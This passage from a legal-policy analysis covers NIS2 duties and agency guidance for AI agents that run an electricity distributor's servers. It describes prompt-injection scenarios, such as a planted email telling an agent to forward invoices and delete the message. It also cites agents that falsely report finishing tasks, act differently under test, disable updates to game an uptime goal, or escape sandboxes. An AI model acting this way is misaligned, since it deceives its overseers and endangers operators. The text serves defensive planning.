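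The agent's night work fits the annex's maintenance rules less well. A company must test security patches before applying them to live systems, and must check that they come from a trusted source and that nobody has tampered with them. The distributor's agent finds an update in a supplier's bulletin and installs it on the outage server straight away, without testing it. The annex lets a company leave out a patch that would do more harm than good, and depart from its usual change procedure in an emergency if it documents the reason. Neither exception clearly permits routinely installing untested updates. To comply, the agent could install the update on a copy of the server, run checks there and only then update the live server, which software can do at night more easily than a tired engineer can.

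Change control also applies to the agent. If a vendor replaces the language model behind a hosted agent, the agent may behave differently even though the distributor has installed nothing. The annex requires companies to assess the potential impact of changes before making them. The distributor can do this only if the vendor notifies it beforehand, so notice needs to be covered in the contract.

Article 21 also requires procedures for assessing whether the measures work, and agents make this difficult. The same agent may handle the same fault differently on two nights, so one successful test proves little. Nannini and colleagues find almost no validated methods for evaluating how agents behave, especially when several work together. They also cite a study by Shapira and colleagues in which agents reported completing tasks when the state of the system showed otherwise. The distributor should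 therefore check the server as well as the ticket. It can test the limits on what the agent can do much more reliably than the agent's judgement. For example, an engineer can log in with the agent's credentials, try to delete a backup and see whether the system blocks the deletion.

Article 21 requires staff training, which under the annex covers secure configuration, known threats and what to do when something goes wrong. The on-call engineer should know what prompt injection looks like and how to suspend the agent. Staff who can connect new tools to the agent probably need the training most, because each connection adds to what an attacker could do.

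An agent also belongs in the inventory of assets, which the annex requires to be complete and up to date. A recital suggests recording each asset's owner, location, last update and end of life. For an agent, it would make sense to add the model version and the tools and accounts it uses. Agents that employees set up without telling the IT department are harder to deal with, since a company cannot manage the risks of software it does not know about.

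The measure on cryptography matters for agents mainly because they use secret keys to connect to other programs. The annex covers how a company stores, changes and revokes such keys. If an engineer pastes a key into the agent's instructions, an attacker may be able to get the agent to reveal it.

### An account with no person behind it

An agent's account can have a name, permissions and a login, much like an employee's, but companies do not rely on permissions alone to control employees. The annex also requires background checks where a role calls for them, which may cover a person's criminal record and past duties, and a disciplinary process for those who break the rules. Neither measure works on an agent, because it has no past to check and no job to lose. The closest substitutes are testing the agent thoroughly before deployment and vetting the people who configure it.

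Authentication is also designed for people. Article 21 calls for multi-factor or continuous authentication "where appropriate". In multi-factor authentication, an employee typically enters a password and then confirms the login on a phone, which an agent doesn't have. If an engineer stored the second factor next to the password so that the agent could use both, anyone who stole one would have the other.

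The implementing regulation defines a "user" as a natural or legal person with access to the company's systems. An agent is neither, so the duty to authenticate users with several factors does not apply to it directly. Access control still covers the agent, because a company's policies must also address access by other systems, which include applications according to a recital. The company must give these systems unique identities, oversee those identities and deactivate any it no longer needs.

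Under ENISA's guidance, the company may similarly record an exception and put other safeguards in place if a user or system cannot support multi-factor authentication for technical reasons. For an agent, these safeguards might include a certificate that works only from one machine or a credential that expires within minutes. The engineer who changes the agent's settings is a user and should still have to use multi-factor authentication.

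The distributor should give the agent its own account rather than let it work through an engineer's. Otherwise, if the agent restarted the server at three in the morning, the log would show that the engineer had done it, and after an incident nobody could tell which of them had done what. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the same reason for separate identities, which also distinguish one agent from another. It recommends managing them much like service accounts, which companies already give to programs.

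The annex requires companies to assign access rights according to need-to-know, least privilege and separation of duties. They must keep a register of these rights and review them regularly. They must also restrict administrator privileges as far as possible and set up accounts used only for administration. An agent that patches servers and also answers staff questions about the holiday rota would not fit this rule, and the distributor would do better to run two agents with separate accounts. Under separation of duties, the patching agent probably should not approve its own changes.

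An agent that serves many people may also reveal data to some who aren't allowed to see it. If the agent can read the payroll and a helpdesk clerk cannot, the clerk may be able to get the figures by asking the agent. Nannini and colleagues argue that an agent must not exceed the access rights of the person it is acting for. The program that carries out the request therefore has to check the clerk's permissions as well as the agent's.

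An agent can do more damage if it can reach the equipment that runs the grid. Nannini and colleagues give the example of an energy company's agent that monitors industrial control systems and fixes faults in them on its own. NIS2 also covers an essential entity's office systems, although they present access to control systems as the trigger for the directive. The annex requires companies to keep systems critical to operations or safety in secured zones and to restrict traffic between zones. An agent that starts in the office network should not have a standing connection to the control room.

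### Why a written instruction is no security control

Developers usually give an agent written instructions, called a system prompt, that describe its task and what it must avoid. Nannini and colleagues argue that a line such as "do not delete files" is not a security control, because an attacker can override it through prompt injection and the model can depart from it even without an attack. They conclude that developers must enforce the limit in the interface through which the model calls its tools, by leaving out the forbidden function.

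Their example is an agent that summarises a user's email, which only requires reading the inbox. Suppose its developer also connects functions for sending and deleting mail, and writes in the system prompt that the agent must never use them. An attacker then emails the user a message instructing the agent to forward the last ten invoices to an outside address and then delete the message. If the model follows that instruction instead of the developer's, it has every function it needs. If the developer had connected only the read function, the model might still try to forward the invoices, but it would have no function to call.

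The read-only agent can still do harm. The same attacker could get it to write a false summary, for example one that lists a new bank account for a supplier. But the user could check before paying, and the invoices would stay where they were.

Nannini and colleagues base their argument on Article 15 of the AI Act, which requires high-risk AI systems to withstand outsiders' attempts to alter their use. For an agent that is not high-risk, access control under NIS2 seems to lead to the same result. An access right is what an account can do, regardless of its holder's instructions, so an accurate register would have to list the email agent's rights to send and delete even if its system prompt forbade both. Anyone reviewing that register for least privilege would remove those rights.

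The argument has a limit, which Nannini and colleagues acknowledge. They cite a survey by Kim and colleagues, which found that current defences do not prevent an agent from doing harm with permissions it legitimately holds. An email agent can do without the send function, but the distributor's agent has to be able to restart servers, because that is its job. The distributor can still make the permission narrower. Nannini and colleagues recommend several ways to do so:

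- Each type of action has its own permission, so that the right to restart a service does not include the right to change its settings.
- The agent receives a credential for the action it is about to take, and the credential expires afterwards.
- The agent's rights shrink when it is working with material from an untrusted source.
- Logs separate the actions that a person started from those that the agent started.

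They also suggest that a person may need to confirm irreversible actions before the agent takes them. While it waits, the agent can continue with any steps that do not depend on the answer. The distributor might let its agent restart the outage server alone but require the on-call engineer's approval before it deletes data or touches a second server.

Written instructions are still worth having because they probably make an agent's bad actions rarer, but nobody can say by how much. Leaving a function out of the agent, by contrast, sets a definite limit on the damage it can do.

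### What managers have to approve

Under Article 20 of NIS2, the management body of an essential or important entity must approve the cybersecurity measures taken under Article 21 and oversee how the entity carries them out. Member states must be able to hold these bodies liable if the entity breaches Article 21. Managers must also take training so that they know enough to identify risks and judge how the entity's security practices affect its services. States need only encourage similar training for other employees.

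Article 20 lets a board approve the set of measures for an agent without predicting what the agent will do, just as boards cannot foresee what each engineer will do on a night shift. The managers' liability under Article 20 is for a breach of Article 21, so an incident does not by itself put them at fault. If the agent restarts the wrong server despite narrow permissions, good logs and a tested way to suspend it, the board has a reasonable defence.

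The comparison with staff is limited, though. A board has long experience of how engineers behave, and a careful engineer usually stays careful. An agent's behavior may change when its vendor updates the model, or gradually as it accumulates stored memory. Under the European Commission's annex, managers, or others with the authority to do so, must formally accept whatever risk remains after the company has taken its measures, which is hard to do responsibly when nobody can estimate how likely that risk is.

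A board can avoid much of this difficulty by deciding how much loss is acceptable instead. Moulinos and Theocharidou give the example of a company that tolerates up to two hours of downtime a month in its most critical systems. The distributor's board could adopt that figure for the outage line, ask which of the agent's permissions could cause more downtime than that, and have engineers remove those permissions or require approval to use them. The board wouldn't need to predict what the agent will do on a given night, but directors would need to understand the difference between a permission and an instruction in a system prompt, which seems a sensible subject for their compulsory training.

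The board must continue to oversee the measures after approving them. The annex requires a review at least once a year, but a new model or tool could reasonably count as a significant change that requires another. Article 21 obliges an entity that finds it does not comply with the required measures to correct this without undue delay. A board that learns in an audit that its agent has unrestricted administrator rights, and leaves them in place until the next budget round, would find it hard to defend the delay. The personal consequences may differ in a ministry or public hospital, because Article 20 does not affect national rules on the liability of public institutions and officials.

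## What cybersecurity agencies have advised on agents

Article 21 of NIS2 requires an electricity distributor to take the state of the art into account, without explaining what that means for an agent. Since 2025, government cybersecurity agencies have published advice that partly explains this. Their main documents do not bind the distributor, but a supervisor could use them to judge what a careful company would have done. The agencies largely agree that an agent should have narrow permissions, but they are much less clear about what it may do without a person's approval.

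### Zero trust in Germany and France

In August 2025 Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) and its French counterpart, ANSSI, published a joint paper, subtitled "Foundation for Secure Agentic Systems", on applying "zero trust" to systems built on large language models. Zero trust means checking every request a program makes, even when the program is inside the company's network. According to ANSSI's summary page, *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* (2026), the agencies recommend limiting these systems' access rights, making their decisions transparent and keeping critical decisions under human supervision. In a talk given for the BSI, *Internationale Kooperationen bei KI zur Bewältigung gemeinsamer Aufgaben*, Kühn (2025) went a little further and advised against fully autonomous operation without human oversight.

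The paper is for system architects, operators and public authorities. It is not mandatory and does not prescribe particular technologies, according to Uniandes' *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust*, an entry in a Colombian university's catalogue of AI policies. The entry also lists the paper's six principles, which are broad. For the distributor's agent, they might work out like this:

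- **Authentication and authorisation:** the outage server checks the agent's identity and rights each time the agent asks for a restart.
- **Input and output restrictions:** a filter strips hidden text from suppliers' bulletins before the agent reads them, and another program rejects any command outside an agreed set.
- **Sandboxing:** the agent runs in a closed environment, from which it can reach only the servers it maintains.
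- **Monitoring, reporting and controlling:** an engineer gets an alert if the agent restarts the same server five times in an hour, and can stop it.
- **Threat intelligence:** the security team follows reports of new attacks on similar agents and tries them on its own.
- **Awareness:** staff learn that an agent's confident answer may be wrong, or may come from an attacker.

Filters are probably the weakest of these protections. The BSI has a separate guide to evasion attacks, which include prompt injection. Security Affairs' *Germany's BSI issues guidelines to counter evasion attacks targeting LLMs* reports that the guide is for developers and IT managers who run a ready-made language model, and that its measures make attacks harder but don't guarantee immunity. The Decoder's *Germany's cybersecurity agency issues new guidelines to protect LLMs from persistent threats* quotes the BSI as admitting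 that there is "no single bullet proof solution". It also describes how Google's Gemini leaked data after processing a manipulated calendar entry. A distributor should therefore assume that some planted instructions will get past its filter, and rely on the sandbox to limit their effects.

The French agency ANSSI also has an older guide, *Security recommendations for a generative AI system*, which covers only the security of a system's architecture, not how well the model performs. It could help the distributor decide where in its network to put the agent, but not assess how well the agent diagnoses a failed server.

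The BSI has been more willing to tell local authorities that some tasks are unsuitable for agents. *Risiken (generativer) KI*, a BSI presentation published by the Deutscher Landkreistag, the association of German counties, uses the example of an office that checks applications. Ordinary software can confirm that the applicant has filled in every field, so the office doesn't need AI for that. A language model can usefully highlight the relevant passages in a long document. An agent could go on to make payments, but the office in the example finds the risk of a wrong payment intolerable. On another slide, an AI approves a building application containing a planted sentence, which claims that there is nothing left to check and that the office must approve the plans at once.

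The BSI may soon issue texts that carry more weight. The same presentation lists two in preparation: requirements on AI for Grundschutz++, the new version of the BSI's catalogue of standard security measures, and a minimum standard for using AI from outside providers. Oppelt's *Grundschutz++* gives October 2026 as the planned publication date for the new method and October 2031 as the end of certification under the old one. A company with a Grundschutz certificate would have a practical reason to follow requirements on AI that it could ignore if they appeared only in a paper of principles.

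The BSI is also working on security criteria and best practices specifically for agents. The headline of osna.fm's *BSI Issues AI‑Agent Security Guidelines, Urges IT Experts Only to Use OpenClaw* is premature, since the spokesperson quoted in the article described work in progress. The BSI did give advice on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that users control through messaging apps. It recommended the program only to IT professionals who know how to secure a server, and suggested running it on a dedicated machine or in a sandbox. The BSI had found malware in many of the "skills", or add-ons, that users share online.

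### ENISA and the authority gap

ENISA's July 2026 paper, written for national authorities, EU policymakers, defenders and service providers, starts from the speed of attackers. ENISA revised it after comments from the network of national CSIRTs, the teams that receive incident reports, and from the EU's network for managing large cyber crises. The paper therefore probably reflects more than one agency's thinking, although its legal notice describes it as ENISA's own views, published for information only.

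Citing industry research, ENISA writes that attackers can weaponise a new vulnerability within 15 minutes of its disclosure, and that the median time from first access to data theft has fallen to 72 minutes. Defenders also have far more vulnerabilities to deal with. One company told ENISA that its count of catalogued vulnerabilities had risen from about 80 in the first quarter of 2025 to nearly 500 in the same quarter of 2026. After it began using frontier AI tools, it found about 500 a day.

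The national agencies that ENISA quotes have the same worry. The Dutch cybersecurity centre observes that defenders used to gain time by discovering a flaw privately, and that autonomous agents remove this advantage because they can turn a flaw into a working attack at machine speed. Ireland's centre advises organisations to review their asset inventories, patching and unsupported components. Belgium's points out that the EU is particularly exposed because it has many small companies and interconnected supply chains. These passages are about attackers' AI and do not cover how an organisation should run its own.

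In many organisations, a change advisory board must approve changes to IT systems before engineers make them. A board that meets weekly can't approve a patch within 15 minutes. ENISA calls this the "authority gap" and argues that the main delay in defending a system is now procedural rather than technical. It concludes that providers of critical services may be forced to adopt autonomous patching, in which software installs updates without waiting for approval. The distributor's agent already installs updates this way.

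ENISA presents the decision as a comparison of two risks. Patching at once makes sense if the chance that the update breaks something, multiplied by the resulting damage, is smaller than the chance that an attacker gets in during the wait, multiplied by the damage from the attack. For example, an update might have a 2 percent chance of taking the outage website down for three hours, while waiting a week brings a 5 percent chance of an intrusion that takes 100 hours to repair. The expected loss is 0.06 hours from patching at once and 5 hours from waiting, so the agent should patch at once. The answer could easily be different for a control-room server, which may be much harder for attackers to reach and where a bad update might cut off power to a district.

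ENISA skews the comparison by calling an AI-driven breach a "near-certainty". That may be true across the whole economy over several years, but the distributor needs to know the probability that a particular flaw will let someone into a particular server this week.

The paper acknowledges that autonomous patching could break systems and cause downtime. ENISA's stakeholders expect more disruption from the increased number of patches alone. If AI also writes the patches, somebody has to check that they do not introduce new flaws, and ENISA expects this checking to become a bottleneck. Small organisations may lack the money and skills to do any of this well.

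Two other dangers in the paper weaken the case further, although ENISA does not connect them to it. Attackers will probably have some exploits before there is a patch for an agent to install. Attackers also get into networks by tampering with trusted software updates. An agent that installs every update within minutes would install the compromised ones too, whereas a company that waited two days might hear about the problem first.

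ENISA accepts that essential services can patch mission-critical systems only so fast. In the short term, it wants these operators to invest in protection that works without a patch or in faster ways to apply patches. For old systems, it mentions segmenting the network, hardening the machines and monitoring them. A distributor can do all three without giving an agent any new authority.

### Human approval at machine speed

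Elsewhere in the same paper, ENISA calls for "human-gated" AI in incident response, meaning that a person must approve the important steps. It also asks national authorities to develop frameworks for AI security tools that give priority to human oversight. But it wants security teams to cut their average times for detecting and responding to an attack to less than ten minutes, and an engineer woken at night may need that long to log in and understand the alert.

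The distributor can resolve part of this conflict by approving a type of action in advance. Its change board could decide once that the agent may install security updates from four named suppliers on office servers, if each update first passes an automatic test on a copy and the agent can restore the old version. Everything else would wait for an engineer. People would still make the critical decision, but weeks before the agent acts.

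The drawback of advance approval is that the board decides when it knows least about the particular update. It also works better for actions that are easy to undo. The board can safely approve disconnecting any infected laptop, because the laptop can easily be reconnected, but an update that changes the format of a database may be impossible to reverse by morning. ANSSI's summary calls for human supervision of critical decisions but doesn't specify which decisions are critical, so the distributor can't tell from it whether a standing approval is enough.

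The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) addresses the same problem from the defender's side in *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026), which starts from the premise that defenders cannot use AI in the same way as attackers. Its author, Dave Chismon, quotes the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that offensive problems are technical and defensive ones political. This helps explain the authority gap. An attacker whose agent crashes a server has lost one target among many, while a utility whose agent crashes one of its own servers has to explain itself to its customers. Approval boards are slow partly because they exist to prevent such crashes.

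### Five kinds of risk

The most detailed advice comes from outside the EU. Agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom jointly produced the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), published on 1 May. Mayer Brown's *Multi-Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes it as the first cybersecurity guidance from these "Five Eyes" countries specifically on agentic AI. The guidance is for governments, critical infrastructure and industry, and includes a disclaimer that it should not be treated as legal advice.

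The agencies divide the risks into five categories and illustrate each with a scenario:

- **Privilege:** a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, and can then change contracts and approve payments under the agent's name.
- **Design and configuration:** a customer support agent checks its permissions only when it starts up. After an attacker takes over a scheduling component, the agent keeps relying on the old permissions, and the attacker moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.
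- **Behaviour:** an employee outside the IT team asks an update agent to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs" while it is at it. The agent does both, because its account allows both.
- **Structure:** a small fault makes several agents hand unclear tasks back and forth until they strain the system. One of them then invents a result, the others accept it, and a malicious tool spreads false information among them.
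- **Accountability:** several agents together approve a wrong payment. Each has made a small part of the decision and the logs are scattered, so the company cannot work out which one caused the error.

A shorter example under behaviour is closer to the distributor's case. An agent with the goal of maximising uptime might disable security updates because they require restarts. The distributor's agent has much the same goal, and if it disabled updates, it would appear to perform very well on an ordinary night. A board that measured the agent only by hours of downtime would not learn about the missing updates until after an attack. The distributor needs a separate program, outside the agent's control, to check how up to date each server is.

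The agencies strongly recommend never giving an agent broad or unrestricted access, and using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. They also suggest that companies consider dropping a repetitive process instead of automating it. This advice is stricter than anything in ENISA's paper and hard to apply. The agencies note that agents increasingly support mission-critical work in critical infrastructure and defence. Germany's Cyberagentur, a federal research agency, considers agents security-critical from the outset because they trigger actions as well as give advice. If that is right, few of a grid company's agents will count as low-risk.

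The recommendations on human approval are more practical. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, must decide when the agent needs approval. An agent should not take high-impact actions without approval, and a person should review any request to delete logs before they are deleted. The agencies suggest approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes, and by a person as well when the stakes are high. Approval by several agents may offer less protection than it seems to if they all run on the same model, since text that misleads one could mislead the rest.

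The agencies list "system resets" among their examples of actions that need a person's review or approval. This need not cover every restart, because they attach the requirement to actions "where the cost of error is high" and tell organisations to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. Requiring approval for every restart would defeat the purpose of the distributor's agent, which could not restart the outage server until an engineer woke up. Restarting a server that has already stopped responding can do little further harm. Installing an update on it is riskier, and restarting a healthy server that 50,000 customers are using is riskier still. The distributor could reasonably let the agent restart an unresponsive server alone but require approval to restart a healthy one in use.

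Much of the remaining advice concerns how to introduce an agent. The agencies recommend starting with little access and autonomy, and adding more only when continuous evaluation supports it. They want agents to stop and ask a person when uncertain, and operators to be able to restore an earlier version that behaved well. But they share Nannini and colleagues' doubts about evaluation methods, and add that agents may behave differently when tested. A distributor that widens its agent's access after three months without incident therefore has only limited evidence that the agent is safe.

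The joint guidance supports both sides of the argument over whether existing laws are enough. It treats AI systems as fundamentally IT systems and advises organisations to manage them within their existing security frameworks, which is close to the European Commission's position. It also says that governance designed for people does not always work for agents and that the relevant standards are immature, much as Csernatoni and Pawlak argue. These views are compatible because some existing controls suit agents better than others. Least privilege is an old rule that suits agents well, but a yearly review of access rights assumes that the account's holder behaves in roughly the same way all year.

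### Britain's interim advice

The NCSC, which co-authored the joint guidance, also published a shorter text in May. According to Greenberg's *NCSC Releases New Guidance on Secure Agentic AI Deployment*, the NCSC advised that an agent is not ready for deployment if the organisation cannot "understand, monitor or contain" its actions. Applied strictly, the requirement to understand an agent's actions would rule out most agents, since the joint guidance describes their decision-making as opaque. The distributor is more likely to meet the requirements to monitor and contain them. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that the NCSC also wanted response plans to cover an agent's failure, misuse and loss of control.

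By August the NCSC had issued more advice. ICAEW's *Cyber roundup*, from a professional body for accountants, says this followed an incident report by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. In the test, the agents had unrestricted access to the open internet. The report found that human review and good security practice were critical to limiting the damage, and rated human vigilance as more important than technical barriers when agents are more capable.

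*NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) describes advice that the NCSC published on 20 August for organisations that build or operate agents. The NCSC says they should first ask how much autonomy the task needs, and should not rely only on the safeguards built into the model or the agent software. For riskier uses, it recommends a robust sandbox that blocks all network connections by default except those the agent needs. It warns that an agent may find weaknesses in the sandbox and escape. It also says each agent should have its own identity, short-lived credentials where possible, and a named person responsible for it.

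The NCSC also wants organisations to be able to halt an agent immediately, if necessary by cutting its connection to the model. This is a useful addition to revoking the agent's credentials. If the distributor runs the agent on its own servers but the agent calls a model over the internet, blocking that connection leaves the agent unable to decide on a next step. Commands it has already sent will still run, so the engineers would have to look for those separately.

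The advice relies heavily on people watching agents in real time. The joint guidance, which the NCSC helped to write, warns that agents can work faster than people can monitor them. A person at a screen may notice an agent behaving strangely for ten minutes, but will probably not catch a deletion that takes two seconds. The distributor needs to block fast, irreversible actions or require approval for them, because engineers who only monitored the agent would discover the loss after it had happened.

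### Where the agencies agree and differ

| Document | Written for | Status | Human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSI and ANSSI, August 2025 | System architects, operators, authorities | Not mandatory | People supervise critical decisions |
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners, May 2026 | Governments, critical infrastructure, industry | General advice | A person approves high-impact actions; agents do only low-risk tasks |
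| ENISA, July 2026 | National authorities, policymakers, defenders, service providers | ENISA's views, for information | People control important steps, but patching may have to be autonomous |
| NCSC, August 2026, as reported by Mascellino | Organisations that build or operate agents | Interim, until formal guidance replaces it | People oversee higher-risk activity and can halt the agent at once |

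All four documents recommend limited access, monitoring and some human control. They are only partly independent, because the NCSC worked on two of them and European agencies often write with Five Eyes agencies. Kühn lists several joint publications by the BSI and its partners, including one from 2025 on AI in industrial control systems. The agreement is still meaningful, because agencies with different legal systems and industries could have left these recommendations out.

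The joint guidance and ENISA differ on what to do when waiting is dangerous. The joint guidance tells organisations to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency, while ENISA thinks a slow defence may be the greater risk. They differ partly because the joint guidance covers any agent that a business might run, whereas ENISA is mainly discussing agents that defend a network. The distributor's agent does both jobs. It closes tickets, where speed is only a convenience, and it installs security updates, where an hour's delay could occasionally let an attacker in.

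ENISA makes the clearest connection to NIS2. It writes that service providers under the directive must prepare their operations for AI-scale threats, and that their risk assessments should combine logging and monitoring with access controls and "runtime AI guards", which check what an AI system does as it runs. It presents its technical guidance on NIS2 as support for this. It also wants human review to help companies meet the 24-hour deadline for reporting incidents. But it does not explain what each measure in Article 21 requires for an agent. The joint guidance refers readers to American frameworks and does not mention NIS2.

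In finance, guidance on AI is more closely connected to the law. *Orientierungshilfe IKT-Risiken bei KI*, from the German financial supervisor BaFin, discusses the IT risks of AI in terms of DORA, the banks' counterpart to NIS2. A bank can therefore see how its supervisor relates AI to the bank's legal duties. An energy supervisor could do the same for NIS2 without waiting for the EU to amend the directive.

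### Advice as evidence of the state of the art

The agencies' advice is not binding, so a supervisor that wants to act against the distributor has to show that the company failed to take appropriate measures under Article 21. The agencies' documents can help establish what was appropriate, because they show that a risk was publicly known by a certain date and that a remedy was available. If the distributor's agent had deleted its own logs in June 2026, the supervisor could point out that the joint guidance had recommended a month earlier that agents have no write access to logs. The same argument would be much weaker for an incident in June 2025, before any of the four documents existed.

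Agency advice is the strongest evidence of the state of the art where several agencies recommend the same inexpensive measure, such as giving an agent its own identity and only the access it needs. A distributor that let its agent share an engineer's administrator account would struggle to defend the choice. Some other recommendations describe practices that are still developing. The joint guidance suggests that agents prove cryptographically that they are running unmodified code, and that companies score how far they trust each agent. A supervisor would be going too far if it treated these measures as the state of the art for a regional utility just because an agency had listed them.

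The distributor could also use the advice to protect itself, by recording which recommendations it followed, which it rejected and why, and showing the record to its supervisor. It will need such a record whatever it decides about autonomous patching, because ENISA's paper supports letting the agent install an urgent update at night, while the joint guidance gives reasons to wake the engineer.

ENISA recommends that national authorities require operators of critical infrastructure to attest each year, as part of an audit, that they meet a zero-trust baseline and can respond to incidents. If a country wrote this into its rules, part of the advice would become mandatory there. Stuttgarter Nachrichten's *BSI wirft KI-Anbietern laxen Umgang mit IT-Sicherheit vor* (2026) reported in October that Claudia Plattner, the BSI's president, considers the AI industry's voluntary commitments insufficient.

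## Duties toward the suppliers of models, agents and tools

The electricity distributor can quickly give its agent an account with narrow permissions, as the agencies recommend. It has much less control over the language model that determines the agent's next step, the servers the agent runs on and the open-source code that connects it to the ticketing system, because other organisations make and run them. NIS2 deals with these organisations mainly in one point of Article 21, which refers to "direct suppliers", but several of them have no contract with the distributor.

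### Who takes part in one restart

Suppose the distributor rents its agent from a vendor as an online service. An alert from the monitoring program reaches the agent through a connector, a small program that links the agent to another system. The vendor's software, which runs on a cloud host's servers, adds its system prompt and a few hundred lines of the monitored server's log, then sends everything to the model developer's interface. The model replies with a request to restart the service, and a second connector carries out the request using the distributor's account.

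| Link in the chain | What it contributes | Usual relationship with the distributor |
|---|---|---|
| Agent vendor | The agent's software, system prompt and updates | Direct supplier |
| Cloud host | Servers and storage | The vendor's supplier |
| Model developer | The language model | Supplier of the vendor or of the cloud host |
| Makers of connectors | Links to tickets, monitoring and email | Varies, since the distributor's own staff may install some |
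| Open-source maintainers | Code inside all of the above | Usually no contract with anyone |

Which company is the direct supplier depends on how the distributor buys access to the model. If the distributor builds its own agent and pays the developer for access, the developer is a direct supplier. If it gets the same model through a cloud host's catalogue, the host is the direct supplier and the developer is one step further up the supply chain.

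### What Article 21 requires

Article 21(2)(d) of the European Union's directive requires an entity's measures to cover supply chain security, including the security aspects of its relationships with direct suppliers and service providers. Article 21(3) also requires the entity to consider the vulnerabilities specific to each direct supplier, the overall quality of its suppliers' products, and their cybersecurity practices, including how securely they develop software.

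The distributor can assess the agent's vendor reasonably well. A vulnerability specific to a 30-person vendor might be that one engineer can update every customer's agent without a colleague's approval. The distributor can judge the product's quality by asking how the vendor limits what the agent's connectors can do. It can judge the vendor's development practices by asking whether the vendor tests the agent against planted instructions before each release, and by requesting the latest results.

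The distributor's duty to assess suppliers seems to extend to the model developer, although this is less clear than for direct suppliers. On a narrow reading, the duty covers only direct suppliers, which would exclude the developer. But the word "including" suggests that direct relationships are only part of supply chain security, and a recital in NIS2 says that entities could also consider risks from suppliers further up the chain. The model also largely determines the quality of the vendor's product, which Article 21(3) requires the distributor to assess. Even the broader reading gives the distributor no right to question the developer, so in practice it has to assess how the vendor chooses, tests and replaces its models.

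An open-source maintainer who publishes a connector for free is probably not a "supplier", since the distributor has no relationship with them to manage. The distributor must still address the security of the code under the separate measure on acquiring and maintaining systems. If its own engineer downloads the connector, nobody else has a duty to the distributor to check it first.

Any assessment also goes out of date when the developer puts a new version of the model behind the same interface. After the update, an agent that used to page an engineer before restarting a server a second time might restart it four times in a row.

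The distributor can detect some of these changes by replaying old alerts to a copy of the agent every night and comparing its choices with earlier ones. If the agent chose correctly in 49 of 50 cases last week and in 41 last night, something has changed. But replays are a poor substitute for advance notice from the vendor, because they can easily miss rare errors. If a new version makes a dangerous choice in 1 percent of cases, a run of 50 alerts has only about a 40 percent chance of showing at least one (1 − 0.99^50).

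### Which suppliers have NIS2 duties of their own

The distributor's task is easier if a supplier has to manage its own risks under NIS2 and answer to a supervisor. The cloud host clearly does if it is large enough. The agent's vendor may be a managed service provider, which NIS2 defines as a company that helps to install, manage, operate or maintain customers' IT through assistance or "active administration", on site or remotely. A vendor whose hosted agent restarts and patches the distributor's servers fits that definition well. The definition does not require a person to do the administration. A vendor that only sells a program for customers to run themselves fits much less well.

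A vendor with 30 staff and €4 million in turnover is normally too small to fall under NIS2, even if its agents hold administrator rights at 40 utilities. A member state could bring it under NIS2 individually, but the authority would first have to notice the vendor. For suppliers this small, the distributor's checks may be the only ones that NIS2 provides.

Whether NIS2 covers a company that sells access to a model depends mostly on the definition of a cloud computing service. The European Union defines this as a digital service that lets customers administer shareable computing resources on demand and reach them remotely. The resources must also be "scalable and elastic", meaning that capacity can grow or shrink with demand.

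There is a good case that selling access to a model meets NIS2's definition of a cloud computing service. A customer can create an API key on the developer's website and start sending requests within minutes, without speaking to anyone. Thousands of customers share the same processors, and the developer assigns more of them as demand grows. A recital in NIS2 counts applications among computing resources and lists software as a service among the types of cloud computing. The CRA's recital on software offered as an online service supports the same reading.

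One argument against classing the model developer as a cloud computing provider is based on what its customers buy. The distributor's vendor sends text to the developer and receives text back, without administering the developer's processors or running its own programs on them. Almost every large website runs on elastic, shared servers, so if the definition of cloud computing covered them all, NIS2 would have had little reason to list online marketplaces, search engines and social networks separately. On this view, the model developer buys cloud computing, often on a very large scale, but sells a different service.

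The first argument seems stronger for developers' business platforms, where customers can also store files, adapt a model to their own data and run code. It is weaker for an interface that only returns text. It fails where a developer only publishes a model for download, because the developer provides no service afterwards. The same company could offer models in all three ways.

Neither recital mentions AI models, so neither settles the question. The European Commission's January 2026 proposal to amend NIS2 would leave the definition of a cloud computing service unchanged. The proposal's recital on unclear scope provisions concerns healthcare providers, electricity producers, hydrogen companies and the chemical sector.

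A model developer that counts as a cloud provider must follow the Commission's detailed annex on risk management, and needs a representative in the EU if it has no establishment there. It must also report significant incidents and, where appropriate, tell the recipients of its service about those likely to affect them. In the example, the recipient is the agent's vendor, so the distributor would learn of the incident only if the vendor passed on the news.

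Without resolving the legal question, a distributor can ask the vendor and the developer whether they have registered as NIS2 entities, in which country and as what type of company. If the answer is clear, the distributor learns which rules and supervisor apply. If a developer replies that NIS2 does not cover it, the distributor can't rely on NIS2 supervision of the model.

### What the AI Act makes model developers hand over

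The AI Act places duties directly on model developers. Under Article 53, the provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, follow a policy on copyright and publish a summary of the content it used for training. It must also give information to companies that intend to build the model into their own AI systems. These duties have applied since August 2025, although providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

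The Act requires model developers to prepare two packages of documents. The fuller one includes how the developer trained and tested the model, and the developer must give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request. The other is for companies that build on the model, and must let them understand its capabilities and limits and meet their own obligations. It must cover at least the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, release date, architecture, input and output formats, maximum input size, licence, the technical means needed to integrate it, and the type and origin of its training data. Developers may withhold trade secrets. Those that release a model under a free and open-source licence need not prepare either package unless the model poses systemic risk.

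The distributor's access to this information depends on whether it buys or builds the agent. If it buys a finished agent, it is a deployer, and Article 53 gives it no right to the developer's documents. The vendor has that right and could share the documents if the developer's confidentiality terms allow it. If the distributor builds its own agent, it is also a provider, so it can ask the developer for the documents directly and complain to the AI Office if it believes the developer has broken the Act. A hospital that builds a small agent in-house could therefore have a stronger legal claim to information about the model than a national grid company that buys one.

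Even the vendor receives less information than a security team would want. The minimum package does not include results of prompt injection tests. Developers must keep the package up to date, but this does not require them to warn anyone before a new version replaces the old one.

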